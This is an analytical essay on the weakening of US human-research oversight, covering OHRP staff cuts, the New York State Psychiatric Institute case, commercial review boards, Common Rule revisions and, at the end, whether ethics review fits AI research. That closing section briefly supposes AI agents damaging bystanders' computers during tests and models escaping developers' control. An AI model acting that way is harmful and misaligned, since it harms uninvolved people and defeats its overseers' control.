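American universities need the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) to approve their assurances, much as British clinics need their licensing authority. OHRP also investigates institutions that break the Common Rule, but universities don't need it to do that. In 2025 the office shrank to about ten people. OHRP still exists and the Common Rule did not change, so research subjects formally have the same protection as before.

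### How the office shrank

Puresource News reports that OHRP was advised in 2000, its first year, to keep at least 42 employees and that it now has ten. The article gets at least two dates wrong, but its staffing numbers are close to those in Steinbrook (2025), an *Outrage of the Month* column for Public Citizen, which puts full strength at about 40 and the staff left after the cuts at about ten.

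Much of the gap between actual and recommended staffing predates these cuts, since Babb had found only 22 employees at the office. Puresource News reports that the office has lost more than half its staff since February 2025, which implies that it previously had a little over 20 people, about half the recommended number. Enforcement had also been falling for years, as Carome (2017) complained in Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*.

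The 2025 losses came through layoffs, resignations and early retirements. The whole health department also shrank, from 92,620 employees in 2024 to 75,134 in December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked*. That is a fall of 19 per cent, and OHRP lost more than twice that share of its staff.

The director, Molly Klote, was among those who left. A retired army colonel who had overseen research at the Department of Veterans Affairs, she had been in the job for about six months when the department moved to dismiss her in the spring of 2025. She fought the decision for months, but it took effect on 18 July. In an interview for *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025), she discussed the work that stopped. NIH had agreed to pay for audits of institutions that nobody had complained about, but the official who made the promise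 retired suddenly and the plan ended.

Klote had also wanted to loosen some of the rules. She doubted that some provisions of the 2018 Common Rule worked but would not change them without data. Veterans Affairs had agreed to fund a post at OHRP for five years to test parts of the rule experimentally, including the requirement that a single board review a study with several sites. The agreement was still unsigned when she left. She had hoped to update OHRP's 2008 guidance on which institutions count as taking part in a study, to cover trials that run partly outside clinics. A shortage of staff can therefore cause drift, in which unchanged rules lose effect as the world changes.

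The department's press secretary said that OHRP "remains fully engaged and capable" of its policy, education and safety work. The office's organisation page, which HHS last reviewed in June 2026, still lists divisions for compliance, education and policy, with all their duties. But according to Puresource News, all three had been without a director for about a year, and the office had stopped its free educational activities and annual workshops. Outsiders cannot easily check how many people work in each division, because the staff directory had disappeared from OHRP's website by May 2025.

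### What OHRP's compliance figures show

OHRP's *DCO Activity Data* gives quarterly counts of active cases, which are ongoing evaluations of institutions, and of incident reports. Institutions must send incident reports about unexpected risks, serious or repeated violations, and suspended studies. As of May 2026, the latest published counts were for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, which ran from October through December 2025.

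| Fiscal year | Active cases in each quarter | Incident reports received |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 17, 15, 15, 14 | 918 |
| 2020 | 14, 11, 11, 11 | 903 |
| 2021 | 11, 12, 14, 13 | 717 |
| 2022 | 15, 12, 13, 13 | 980 |
| 2023 | 13, 13, 14, 13 | 1,036 |
| 2024 | 12, 11, 10, 11 | 1,145 |
| 2025 | 10, 5, 2, 2 | 967 |
| 2026, first quarter | 3 | 183 |

Active cases declined slowly until 2024 and then collapsed, even though institutions sent between 212 and 266 incident reports in each quarter of fiscal 2025, which is within the usual range. Complaints about research that the Common Rule covers rose from 25 in the first quarter of that year to 47 in the same quarter a year later.

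The layoffs don't seem to explain the whole collapse, because the case count had already halved, from ten to five, by the quarter that ended in March 2025, and the staff losses began only in February. Some of those cases may have been finished, but the figures don't distinguish completed cases from abandoned ones. A dispute over one consent form and an investigation of an entire hospital also count as one case each. OHRP can respond to an allegation without opening a formal case, and it generally doesn't publish what it does then.

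OHRP conducts some evaluations "not for cause", meaning that nobody has made a substantial allegation against the institution. These made up six of its 15 active cases at the start of fiscal 2022, but there were none at the end of 2025. Without them, OHRP learns of a problem only if someone complains or the institution reports it. One of OHRP's criteria for choosing an institution for such an evaluation is that it has reported few incidents, since it may be well run or may be failing to report its problems.

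Institutions filed 183 incident reports in the last quarter of 2025, the fewest since the summer of 2021. A government shutdown took up part of that quarter, and the administration had cancelled many research grants, so there may have been less to report. Institutions may also have become less careful about reporting to an office that seldom follows up, and the count alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

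### A death at the New York State Psychiatric Institute

OHRP's last big investigation began when the office had about twice its present staff. Researchers at the New York State Psychiatric Institute were testing whether L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease, could relieve depression in older adults. According to the OHRP letter that later halted research there, *June 23, 2023* (2023), the approved protocol admitted only people who were not taking medication for depression. The researchers enrolled someone who was taking antidepressants, gradually withdrew the drugs, and then waited three weeks. Neither the protocol nor the consent form mentioned the withdrawal or its risks. The participant was assigned to the placebo group and died by suicide.

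The institute's review board learned of the death on 26 July 2021 and stopped new enrolment on 11 August. The institute reported the incident to OHRP on 23 August but did not mention the withdrawal of medication. The National Institute of Mental Health, the part of NIH that funded the trial, noticed the omission when it compared the protocol with what the researchers had done. It alerted OHRP on 26 October.

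Officials from both agencies spent five days at the institute from 29 November. The researchers had taken ten participants off medication so they could join the trial. Auditors checked 45 participants' files and found 41 in which they could not confirm eligibility. The lead researcher said that supervised withdrawal was standard in his clinic and that the team had accidentally left it out of the protocol.

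The review board had also failed. For another of the same researcher's trials, it had asked him to describe the withdrawal in both the protocol and the consent form. He added it only to the protocol, but the board still approved the consent form several times. Members told the officials that recruiting new colleagues was hard, and the board's director was doing work that two directors had once shared.

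Further audits found violations by four other investigators. In June 2023 the institute paused all its research on people, and on 23 June OHRP restricted its assurance. The restriction stopped every study there that the health department funded, except where continuing was better for participants. The institute had halted 417 studies in all, according to *HHS suspends research at New York psychiatric hospital* in Becker's Hospital Review.

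The restriction lasted until 10 January 2025. In the letter lifting it, HHS said the institute would send its studies to an outside review board while it rebuilt its own. Monitors would check each study before it enrolled anyone, after the first and third participants joined, and after six months. Puresource News reports that the institute had also signed an agreement with HHS in December 2024 that required monthly progress reports and at least one site visit in the first year.

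OHRP closed the investigation on 17 April 2025, during the staff cuts. In its closing letter, published by HHS, OHRP expects monthly reports until at least December 2026 but says only that it intends to make a site visit in the future, "resources permitting". According to Puresource News, the visit has not taken place. The claim rests on a single article, which also misdates the end of the restriction by about three months, but the wording of OHRP's letter makes it easy to believe.

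The missing visit matters because a written report had already misled OHRP once in this case. The institute's monthly reports could also be misleading, although outside monitors now check its studies too. It is also unclear who at OHRP is left to read the reports. The acting director who signed the closing letter has since retired early, and Lisa Buchanan, who ran the compliance division, has left. Buchanan told STAT, in an article partly reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that the case had taken 60 to 70 per cent of her division's time. An office half the size could hardly handle another case like it.

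Other agencies did some of this work alongside OHRP. The institute of mental health found the omission that started the investigation, and NIH suspended its own grants for research on people at the psychiatric institute. The Food and Drug Administration inspected the review board in early 2023 and sent it a warning letter the following year (FDA's *New York State Psychiatric Institute IRB* (2024)). The Office of Research Integrity, which investigates scientific misconduct for the health department, later found that the lead researcher had recklessly misreported who was eligible (Retraction Watch's *Former Columbia University psychiatrist committed research misconduct, says federal watchdog*).

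But those agencies have lost people too. NIH and the Food and Drug Administration each shrank by about a fifth. The Office of Research Integrity had published only two findings of misconduct by mid-December 2025, compared with about ten in a typical year, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025). It published only three in 2021, so one low year is weak evidence that enforcement has declined. The office's staff list had also disappeared from its website. The department said the work was continuing, much as it had said of OHRP.

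### Why staff cuts meet little resistance

To weaken the Common Rule openly, the health department would normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments and try to persuade the other agencies to join. It apparently plans to do this. *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* (butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid, 2026), a post for a Minnesota protest group, describes a planned change, listed on the federal regulatory agenda, that would loosen the rules on consent and exempt more research from review. The post is campaign material and a poor guide to the final text, but it shows that opponents can attack a proposed rule before it takes effect.

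The staff cuts did not have to go through public comment. The Public Health Service Act provides for a process to deal with violations of subjects' rights, but it doesn't set the number of people who run it. Closing OHRP would have been more conspicuous, because universities would soon have asked who would approve their assurances. Ten people can presumably keep the approvals moving, and universities have little reason to protest that inspectors have stopped coming. Most of the protest came from research ethics staff. Ivy Tillman, who heads their association, said the office had lost knowledge that takes years to build.

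Any harm from the cuts will probably appear late. The board at the psychiatric institute approved an incomplete consent form in October 2020. Federal officials found this more than a year later, and only because a death in a different trial led them to visit. Without that visit, nobody would have counted the form as a violation. An office with fewer investigators finds fewer violations, so weaker enforcement can look like better behaviour.

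Even when someone is hurt, it is hard to show that staff cuts were to blame. OHRP inspected few institutions when it had 20 employees, so a critic would have to argue that one of those few inspections would have been at the hospital where the injury happened, and early enough to prevent it. It is easier to connect an injury with a repealed rule, because the critic can identify the safeguard that would have applied.

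The cuts look more like indifference than a plan to weaken research oversight. Buchanan thinks the administration "literally just squashed us like a bug", but the department was cutting staff almost everywhere, and it dismissed a director who says she shared the administration's wish to deregulate. Cutting staff is equally easy with or without such a plan, and a future government that did want to stop enforcement could use the same method.

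### The Chemical Safety Board

The same administration has openly tried to close another small overseer, so far without success. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board investigates why chemical plants explode or leak. Congress created it in 1990, frustrated that existing agencies were not investigating major chemical disasters properly, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). The board had no money at first and began work only in 1998. It cannot fine anyone or write rules, but it has made more than 1,000 safety recommendations with fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million.

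President Trump has proposed eliminating the Chemical Safety Board's funding six times (Sherwood, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, 2026). For fiscal 2026, the White House asked for the funding to be "permanently canceled", and the board itself requested zero dollars, according to The Spokesman-Review. A House bill would have provided $8.2 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee voted 26 to 2 for a bill that kept the full $14.4 million (Safety+Health, *Senate committee advances bill that would preserve Chemical Safety Board funding*). Congress funded the board, and Trump signed the law (King & Spalding, *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget*, 2026).

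CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* again gives the president's figure as $0, and House Republicans again proposed about $8.2 million. Then, on 26 May 2026, a tank holding 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The board opened an investigation within a day. Longview's representative sat on the House committee that was about to debate the cut, and Patty Murray, a senator from Washington, was a senior member of the corresponding Senate committee. Just over a week after the disaster, the House committee approved $14 million (KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026)).

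Congress has not yet settled the full-year amount. A stopgap law funds federal agencies until 11 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). On 12 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill that covers the board.

Longview probably helped save the board's funding in the House, but it cannot explain why Congress had also refused every earlier request to end that funding. A better explanation is that the board has its own line in the budget. Only Congress can abolish that line, and members from places with chemical plants would have to defend the decision at home, whereas the health secretary could shrink OHRP without asking Congress. Chemical disasters are also hard to overlook. Eleven deaths at one mill bring reporters and a governor to the scene, while a suicide in a drug trial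 may at first look like a private tragedy.

The chemical industry also wants to keep the board. Its main trade association, the American Chemistry Council, has lobbied the White House and Congress on the board's behalf, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. The industry has reason to support the board, because companies can learn from a competitor's accident and the board cannot punish them for their own. An overseer that can stop work, as OHRP can, may find industry support harder to win.

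The White House argues that the board duplicates the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the workplace safety regulator. All three may investigate the same explosion, but the two regulators mainly ask whether a company broke existing rules. After a fatal leak at a DuPont plant in West Virginia in 2010, the board blamed poor planning, poor communication and postponed maintenance, failures that can occur without breaking any specific rule. An independent board can also criticise the regulators. In 2026 the board called the administration's plan to relax chemical safety rules "a significant step backwards".

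The White House budget office also calls the board "an unconstitutional independent agency". The Slaughter ruling, issued four weeks after that statement, strengthened the president's claim to control the board's members, but it did not require Congress to stop funding the board.

Funding has not fully protected the Chemical Safety Board's capacity, though. Congress kept funding the board during Trump's first term, but he appointed only one new member, and unfinished investigations piled up, some dating back to 2016. The board cleared the backlog in December 2023, under President Biden. Its budget has been flat since then while prices have risen. In Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*, former member Catherine Sandoval estimates that about eight chemical incidents are reported every month and says the board can investigate only a small share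 of them.

An administration can also leave money unspent. Congress gave the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a research agency within the health department, $345 million for fiscal 2026. Its staff had fallen from 298 to 103 by December 2025, and CBS News' *Trump administration has quietly throttled an agency* (2026) found that the agency had spent less than $15 million on grants. The Chemical Safety Board is short of members, with three of its five seats empty in mid-2026. Biden had nominated both remaining members. Members serve five-year terms and must approve every investigation report, so if both terms end before the president appoints anyone else, the board could have a full budget and working investigators but nobody to approve their reports.

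## Whether review boards that last still protect people

American review boards have lasted longer than nearly every other body created after the research scandals of the 1970s, and nearly all medical research on people still needs their approval. But after fifty years, nobody can say with much confidence whether their review makes the people in those studies any safer.

### What government auditors found

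In June 2020 several members of Congress asked for an investigation of the boards, particularly the commercial ones. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, responded with *Institutional Review Boards: Actions Needed to Improve Federal Oversight and Examine Effectiveness* (2023). The GAO counted 2,303 boards that had recently reviewed research the health department funded or the FDA regulated. They belonged to 1,780 organisations, and just over half the boards were at universities.

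Federal inspectors seldom visit review boards. Before the staff cuts of 2025, OHRP officials told the GAO that they aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. At four a year, they would need more than 400 years to inspect every organisation once. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between fiscal 2010 and 2021, compared with 336 routine visits in fiscal 1999. Both agencies choose which organisations to inspect partly by how much research they review, so inspectors probably visit the busiest boards more often than these averages suggest. Neither agency had worked out how many inspections would be enough.

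Inspectors check whether a board followed the regulations, but neither agency has assessed whether following them protects anyone. This is difficult to assess, partly because researchers have no validated measure of a board's effectiveness. Sponsors, investigators and universities also have duties to protect participants, so when nobody gets hurt, it is hard to tell whether the board made the difference. The GAO recommended that the health department convene experts to find a way to measure effectiveness, and the department agreed. The health secretary's advisory committee, SACHRP, spent much of a March 2023 meeting on the question, according to PRIM&R (2023), and adopted a formal recommendation before it closed in 2025.

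Academic research has much the same gap. A 2011 systematic review by Abbott and Grady, still near the top of the University of Pennsylvania's reading list on the subject, *Resources*, found some forty empirical studies of American boards. The studies described who sat on the boards, how long reviews took and how much boards differed, but contained very little about whether boards protected participants. A research group trying to fill the gap calls the work long overdue in the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*.

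### The same study before 43 boards

There is better evidence on whether boards agree with one another. In the early 2000s, Green, Lowery and colleagues had to get the same protocol approved for each of the 43 Veterans Affairs primary care clinics in a planned observational study. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006) reports that only ten sites gave the study expedited review, although it was designed to qualify. Another 31 sent it to a full board, one rejected it as too risky, and one exempted it from review even though it did not qualify for exemption.

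Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286, and the team's staff spent about 4,680 hours seeking it. Reviewers at twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and at two sites they insisted on those changes.

The Institute for Progress cites a review of 52 studies that found the same pattern more widely, with boards differing in speed and judgement even on identical protocols. Some disagreement is reasonable, since two careful boards could differ on how much to pay volunteers, and a hospital may know something about its own patients that outsiders do not. But if one board exempts a study as harmless and another rejects it as too dangerous, at least one of them is wrong.

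The Veterans Affairs study is stronger evidence about burden than about protection. It carried little risk, so 42 of the 43 sites were presumably right to let it go ahead, and they differed mainly in how much work they demanded first. Boards might agree more or less often about a dangerous drug trial. Finding out would require sending many boards a protocol with a known, serious flaw and counting how many noticed it.

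### When a complete file becomes the aim

Babb points out that federal auditors mostly check procedures, so a board needs proof that it followed them for every decision. An audit is unlikely, but a missing document could cause serious trouble in one. A sensible administrator will therefore spend time documenting even a study that could hardly hurt anyone.

The Institute for Progress describes a rare-disease study that took two and a half years to approve, even though it used only samples already stored in a biobank. Such studies normally qualify for an exemption or expedited review, since the main danger is a breach of privacy. The university discouraged the researchers from writing their own application and sent them to an employee whose job was to write applications for the board. Six months passed before there was a first draft. The Institute for Progress learned of the case through informal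 interviews while arguing for reform, so it may well be an extreme one.

Green and colleagues found a milder version of the same thing. About three quarters of their sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12 per cent required a substantive change. Most of the others that returned it wanted different wording in the consent form. Clear wording can help participants, but revising it takes up hours that staff could have spent finding out what researchers tell people when asking for consent.

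Good records help protect people because outsiders need them to discover failures, such as the unapproved withdrawal of medication at the New York State Psychiatric Institute. But a board can produce a perfect file without having thought much about the risk, and an auditor reading the file may not be able to tell.

### Review as a paid service

Commercial review boards are not part of any hospital or university. The GAO calls them "independent" boards, a term that also covers non-profit boards. The first commercial board opened in 1968. Demand grew after 1981, when the FDA began requiring review of trials run outside institutions, such as in private doctors' offices. It grew again as drug companies paid for more research. By about 1989, these companies were spending more on clinical trials than NIH's entire budget.

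Federal officials then made outside boards easier to use. In 2006 the FDA recommended that trials with many sites choose a single board. From 2009 OHRP took steps to assure hospitals that they would not be liable for an outside board's violations.

Independent boards make up about 2 per cent of American review boards, but the share of investigational drug research they reviewed rose from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021. The 2021 figure may overstate the trend, since the pandemic had restricted research at universities and hospitals. Two companies, WCG and Advarra, reviewed 92 per cent of the research that went to independent boards in 2021, or about 44 per cent of all the drug research in the GAO's data. Both grew by buying smaller boards with money from private-equity firms, which typically buy companies, merge them and sell them at a profit.

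A trial's sponsor chooses the commercial board that reviews it, pays that board and can take the next trial elsewhere. This invites regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Babb reports that in 2018 the largest commercial board charged $1,864 for a study plus $1,076 for each principal investigator. At those rates, a trial with fifty investigators would bring in more than $55,000 before any fees for later changes, and a large drug company may run many such trials.

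Most of the experts the GAO interviewed worried that investors' interest in profit and speed had made these boards less attentive to harm. After the GAO's report came out, Senator Warren's office (2023) blamed the private-equity takeovers for worsening conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. Other people told the GAO that the investors' money had paid for well-trained staff, and even two boards without such investors said it had improved training across the field.

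The best-known evidence against commercial boards comes from an earlier GAO investigation. In 2009 its investigators made up a medical device, a gel for surgeons to pour into a patient's abdomen, and asked three independent boards to approve a human trial. They falsely claimed in the application that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale. Two boards refused. The third, Coast IRB, approved the trial without checking the claim. It then agreed to stop taking on new FDA-regulated studies and later went out of business.

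The investigators also invented a review board and succeeded in registering it with OHRP. Health department officials replied that they did not check whether registrations were true, lacked the staff to do so and did not think it worthwhile. OHRP later added a warning to its website that registration does not mean anyone has judged a board competent.

Supporters of commercial boards answer that these boards are faster and more consistent. Four independent boards told the GAO that they took about a week to begin reviewing a study, while three boards at institutions reported three to eight weeks. For final approval, two independent boards reported about three weeks and two institutional boards about eighteen. These samples are very small. A RAND study of 263 government, hospital and university boards found that even university boards averaged only 44 days for studies that went to a full board,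 so the two institutional boards that reported about eighteen weeks were probably unusually slow.

Commercial boards can be faster without being careless, because they pay their members and may meet several times a week, while professors on university boards fit reviews around their other work. But university boards spend part of their review time improving a study's design, and a sponsor who pays for a faster review may lose those improvements.

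A single board is consistent, as claimed, in the sense that it gives every site the same answer. The Institute for Progress adds that a board reviewing thousands of protocols a year learns to recognise common problems. But a single board's mistake reaches every site at once, whereas one of dozens of local boards might have caught it.

University boards are also subject to capture. Their members work alongside the researchers they review, and some have their own ties to industry. The GAO cites a 2015 survey of academic board members in which a quarter of those who reported a conflict of interest had voted on a protocol it affected. The 2009 investigation does not show which kind of board is more vulnerable, because the GAO did not send its invented gel to any university. It is alarming that one of the three boards that received the gel failed the test, but university boards might have done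 no better.

### Research that no board has to see

Review boards cannot protect people in studies they never review. Privately funded research on a new surgical technique, for example, may fall outside both the Common Rule and the FDA's rules. Most research on stored tissue or data also goes unreviewed if the researchers cannot identify the people it came from. These gaps are old, but they grow as more research relies on private money or large databases.

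In 2015 the health department and fifteen other federal departments and agencies proposed to narrow both gaps. Their proposal would have extended the Common Rule to some clinical trials without federal funding, and required consent for research on tissue samples even with the names removed. The final version, the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), left out both changes. It also created new exemptions for low-risk research, some of which still require a brief privacy check.

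The 2017 revision also added some protections. Researchers must now put the key facts about a study near the start of the consent form, and many clinical trials must post their forms publicly. The revision lets people give broad consent for future research on their identifiable samples and data. Officials estimated that the changes would save about $1.9 billion over ten years and cost $528 million. They also listed better protection of participants as a benefit but did not quantify it.

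Universities could once close part of the gap in oversight of research without federal funding by ticking a box on the assurance they file with OHRP. This committed them to apply the Common Rule to nearly all their research on people, whoever paid for it, as Kelly (2024) explains in *The Implications of "checking the box" on Your Federalwide Assurance*. OHRP could then investigate a privately funded study there much as it would a federally funded one.

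Officials announced in 2017 that they would remove the box because it imposed an unnecessary administrative burden, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Major Effects of Revised Common Rule on Regulation of Clinical Research* (2017). Eight years later, in June, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) set out the plan, and HHS says that OHRP updated the assurance in March 2026. Universities may keep applying the rule to all their research as internal policy, but OHRP does not oversee the privately funded research.

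The new Federalwide Assurance form should take 20 minutes to complete instead of 30, according to *OHRP Updates the Federalwide Assurance (FWA)* by CITI Program, a company that trains research staff. Some states, including Virginia, had tied their own protections to a box on the old form, so they may have to change their laws.

Little enforcement will be lost immediately, because OHRP had only three active cases at the end of 2025. The larger loss is that even a better-staffed OHRP would have no authority over these studies, so complaining to it would not help participants. Many institutions may still send all their research to a board, as federal officials hoped in 1966, but they no longer promise the government that they will.

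### The planned revision of the Common Rule

The health department plans to loosen the Common Rule further. The plan is listed as RIN 0937-AA16 on the federal regulatory agenda, a public list of rules that agencies intend to write. The department argues that the current framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research", as quoted in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a post on a blog critical of the administration. On 20 September 2026 the department was still working on the proposed rule.

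Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports on the Israeli science site Hayadan that the department wants to exempt more low-risk research, make trivial changes to approved studies easier and clarify what "undue influence" means. It hopes this will let boards focus on dangerous research. The department also acknowledges in the entry that some studies would receive less oversight and that institutions might apply the new rules differently. In early October there was still no text of the exemptions, so nobody could tell which studies would be exempt or who would decide.

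Gill treats the plan as an attack on informed consent. As Blizovsky points out, that goes further than the entry, which does not abolish the requirement to obtain consent. But the definition of undue influence still matters, because the term covers pressure that involves no threat, as when a doctor recruits patients who depend on that doctor for treatment. A narrower definition could allow such recruitment, though a clearer one might help if it stopped boards from treating every generous payment as suspect.

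The case for more exemptions is harder to judge. The Common Rule already allows exemptions and expedited review, and a board can waive consent under strict conditions. If universities don't use these options because they fear an audit, adding more may not help much. Letting researchers decide whether their own studies are exempt would save time, but they are also the people who most want the studies to start.

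### The argument that boards cost lives

Some critics think the boards do more harm than good even when they work as intended. When a board delays a trial, it also delays any treatment the trial shows to be effective, and some patients die in the meantime. The Institute for Progress quotes the term "invisible graveyard" for these patients, who never learn that a faster review might have saved them.

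In 2011 Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, published a way to estimate how many people die because review delays research. It multiplies the lives a treatment saves each year by the years of delay. If a treatment would save 10,000 people a year and review delays it by six months, the delay causes 5,000 deaths. Their main example was ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments that reported in 1988 and found that aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug each reduced deaths by roughly a quarter. By this method, the delays to ISIS-2 caused several thousand deaths, far more than anyone has attributed to the research scandals that led to review boards.

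The critics also explain why boards would keep making this mistake. Reporters and federal inspectors arrive when a participant dies in an approved study, but not when a patient dies waiting for a treatment. Boards therefore have much more reason to prevent deaths in studies than to think about deaths from delay. Whitney argues in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) that each scandal made review stricter and that little relaxed it in between. The shutdowns of 1998 to 2001 fit this account well, but the 2017 revision fits it less well because it loosened several requirements without any great public outcry over delay.

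Schneider goes further in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) and rejects the whole system of licensing research in advance. He compares the boards to a court with no clear law, no published reasons and no appeal, and doubts that such a body could make good decisions even with conscientious members. The historian Schrag objects to the boards reviewing interviews and oral history, because a conversation between adults is rarely as dangerous as a medical experiment.

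The critics can cite the US health department, which acknowledged in 2011 that some boards tend to overestimate both the size and the probability of foreseeable risks.

### What the defenders can answer

The ISIS-2 estimate is based on a trial that succeeded. Many trials test treatments that turn out to be useless or harmful, and delaying one of those causes few deaths and may even prevent some. When a board reviews a protocol, it doesn't know which kind of trial it has. A fair estimate would average the lives lost or saved by delay across all trials. The average loss per trial would be much smaller than the ISIS-2 figure, although the total might still be large.

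It is also hard to say how much delay is avoidable. In INVESTED, a trial of flu vaccines for heart patients, sites that handed review to a central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 at sites that did not, a useful saving of about six weeks. But some sites that had formally given up their review still carried out part of it, and faster approval does not help patients if the trial is still held up by other steps, such as negotiating the hospital's contract.

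The harms that boards prevent are even harder to count than the deaths from delay. If a board persuades a researcher to lower a dose, there may be no injury to record, and nobody can be sure the original dose would have caused one. Researchers also drop dangerous plans before submitting them because they expect a board to object, and a study of board minutes would miss those decisions.

Defenders of review boards can point to what researchers did before review was common, such as the 22 experiments that Beecher described in 1966. The comparison suggests that boards help, but medical training, the law and public attitudes have also changed since then, so review can't explain all of the improvement. The death of Ellen Roche at Johns Hopkins is better evidence of what review can do, because a board that had looked up hexamethonium, the drug she was given, would have had grounds to stop the study.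 Her death is equally good evidence that boards sometimes fail to make such checks.

Neither side can show whether boards prevent more deaths than they cause. Critics have good evidence, including the Veterans Affairs study and the biobank case, that boards waste time on low-risk research, and almost nobody defends a two-year wait to use stored samples. Their claim about dangerous research is much weaker, because it depends on a few successful trials. This evidence supports reviewing surveys and stored data more lightly, but abolishing review because of it would risk other people's safety.

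### Whether burden turns people against oversight

In surveys cited by the Institute for Progress, researchers say they support the ethical principles behind the boards but dislike how boards apply them. Some dissatisfied researchers have turned to other boards. In 1998 four New York medical centres set up BRANY, a board outside their own institutions, because their reviews were too slow and costly to attract industry-funded trials. By 2021 about 46 per cent of accredited organisations, excluding independent boards, sent more than a tenth of their protocols to outside boards. Slow local review therefore seems to have helped commercial boards grow without reducing the amount of research that gets reviewed.

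Governments have also cited the burden of review as a reason to loosen the rules. The department complained of "burden, delay and ambiguity" in 2011 under a Democratic president, and the 2026 agenda entry contains a similar complaint under a Republican one. In July 2026 the health department began a wider effort, Operation TrialBlazer, to speed up clinical trials. It argued that slow federal decisions and redundant reviews were driving early trials abroad. Mondaq's *Operation TrialBlazer* puts the American share of first-phase trials at about 25 per cent, down from about 45 per cent in 2010, while China's rose from about 5 to about 30 per cent. The figures are rough, and nobody has shown how much of the shift is due to review boards rather than to lower costs or Chinese government funding.

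The department admires Australia, among other countries, for its speed. Trials there can begin within 70 days of submitting a final protocol, though they still need approval from an ethics committee. Under the country's notification scheme, that committee does the main review and the national regulator usually just receives notice of the trial. Australia evidently saves time by not having two bodies judge the same protocol, so a government can speed up trials without giving up ethics review.

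It is hard to know how much the complaints about burden influenced the current plans. President Trump signed a general order to deregulate eleven days after taking office, and the department might have looked for rules to cut even if researchers had been content. But many researchers already saw the burden as a reason to loosen the rule, which probably makes a looser one harder to oppose. Boards could weaken that reason by spending less time on harmless studies. The department says it wants boards to concentrate on dangerous research instead, but by early October it had published nothing that would require them to use the saved time that way.

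## What research ethics review can and cannot do for AI

Universities already have committees that consider whom a study might hurt before it can begin, and people have asked whether those committees, or new ones like them, could do the same for AI. In 2013 the law professor Ryan Calo suggested that companies set up "consumer subject review boards" for experiments on their customers. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, described a Stanford University panel that AI researchers must satisfy before they receive certain grants. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) recommended that existing ethics committees consider what AI research may do to society as well as to participants.

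These proposals mostly concern research projects. It is harder to see how the method would work for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies build.

### Who counts as a subject

The Common Rule covers only research on human subjects. Under the health department's 1981 definition, reprinted by the National Academies, a human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains either data through "intervention or interaction" or identifiable private information. The 2018 version of the rule adds biological samples to the definition but otherwise leaves it much the same.

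A lot of AI research involves neither interaction with people nor private information. A team that trains a model on public web pages never interacts with the people who wrote them, and text that anyone can read is generally not private. Bernstein and colleagues report that boards like Stanford's don't review studies of algorithms because they regard them as research about algorithms rather than people. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that American boards don't have to review most work on existing datasets, including the benchmarks researchers use to compare models.

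Some AI research does have human subjects, for example when volunteers talk to a chatbot and researchers record how their opinions change. Health research often uses both stored data and human subjects. As with other stored data, a hospital can train a diagnostic model on old scans without review if it removes the names. It needs a board's approval only when doctors try the model on patients. By then the team has long since chosen its data, and if the scans left out some groups of patients, the fault is hard to correct. In a 2021 article, *Governing AI-Driven Health Research*, Phoebe Friesen and colleagues concluded that both university and industry review boards would have to adapt to this kind of work.

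The people an AI system harms are usually not subjects in the study. They may be loan applicants whom a biased model turns down, or people whose computers an AI agent damages during a test. The Common Rule has review boards weigh risks to subjects, so it gives the boards no clear duty to protect bystanders, even those hurt during the research.

### The clause on long-range effects

When a study does have subjects, a second limit applies. Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, boards weighing risks and benefits should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. The clause gives effects on public policy as an example. eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* reproduces the Justice Department's copy of the rule, which has the same wording as the health department's on this point.

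Suppose a researcher recruits a hundred biology students to find out whether a chatbot helps them plan how to grow a dangerous virus. The board would review the consent form, the confidentiality of the answers and any hazards in the laboratory. A terrorist might also learn from the published results which chatbot to use, but the board should not consider that risk in its decision, because it would be an effect of applying the knowledge.

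Most harms that people discuss in AI governance are of this kind. Discrimination by automated systems, mass surveillance, job losses, help with weapons and models that escape their developers' control would arise mainly when someone uses what the research produced. A board can still deal with harm to participants, such as distress, deception or a breach of privacy, but this is a small part of AI governance.

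The clause also makes the weighing lopsided, because a board may count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit but must leave out any harm from applying it. When reviewing an experiment on AI persuasion, for example, the board counts what the public could learn about manipulation but ignores how manipulators could use the findings.

There is still a decent case for the clause. Its example suggests that the drafters did not want boards to block research because members disliked its political implications. Volunteers on hospital review boards are also poorly placed to predict what a technology will do to society. Schneider's objection that boards censor research without clear law or any appeal would be much stronger if boards could refuse a study for its effects on the labour market. The clause restricts only what review boards consider, so a university can give the wider question to a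 different committee, as Stanford did.

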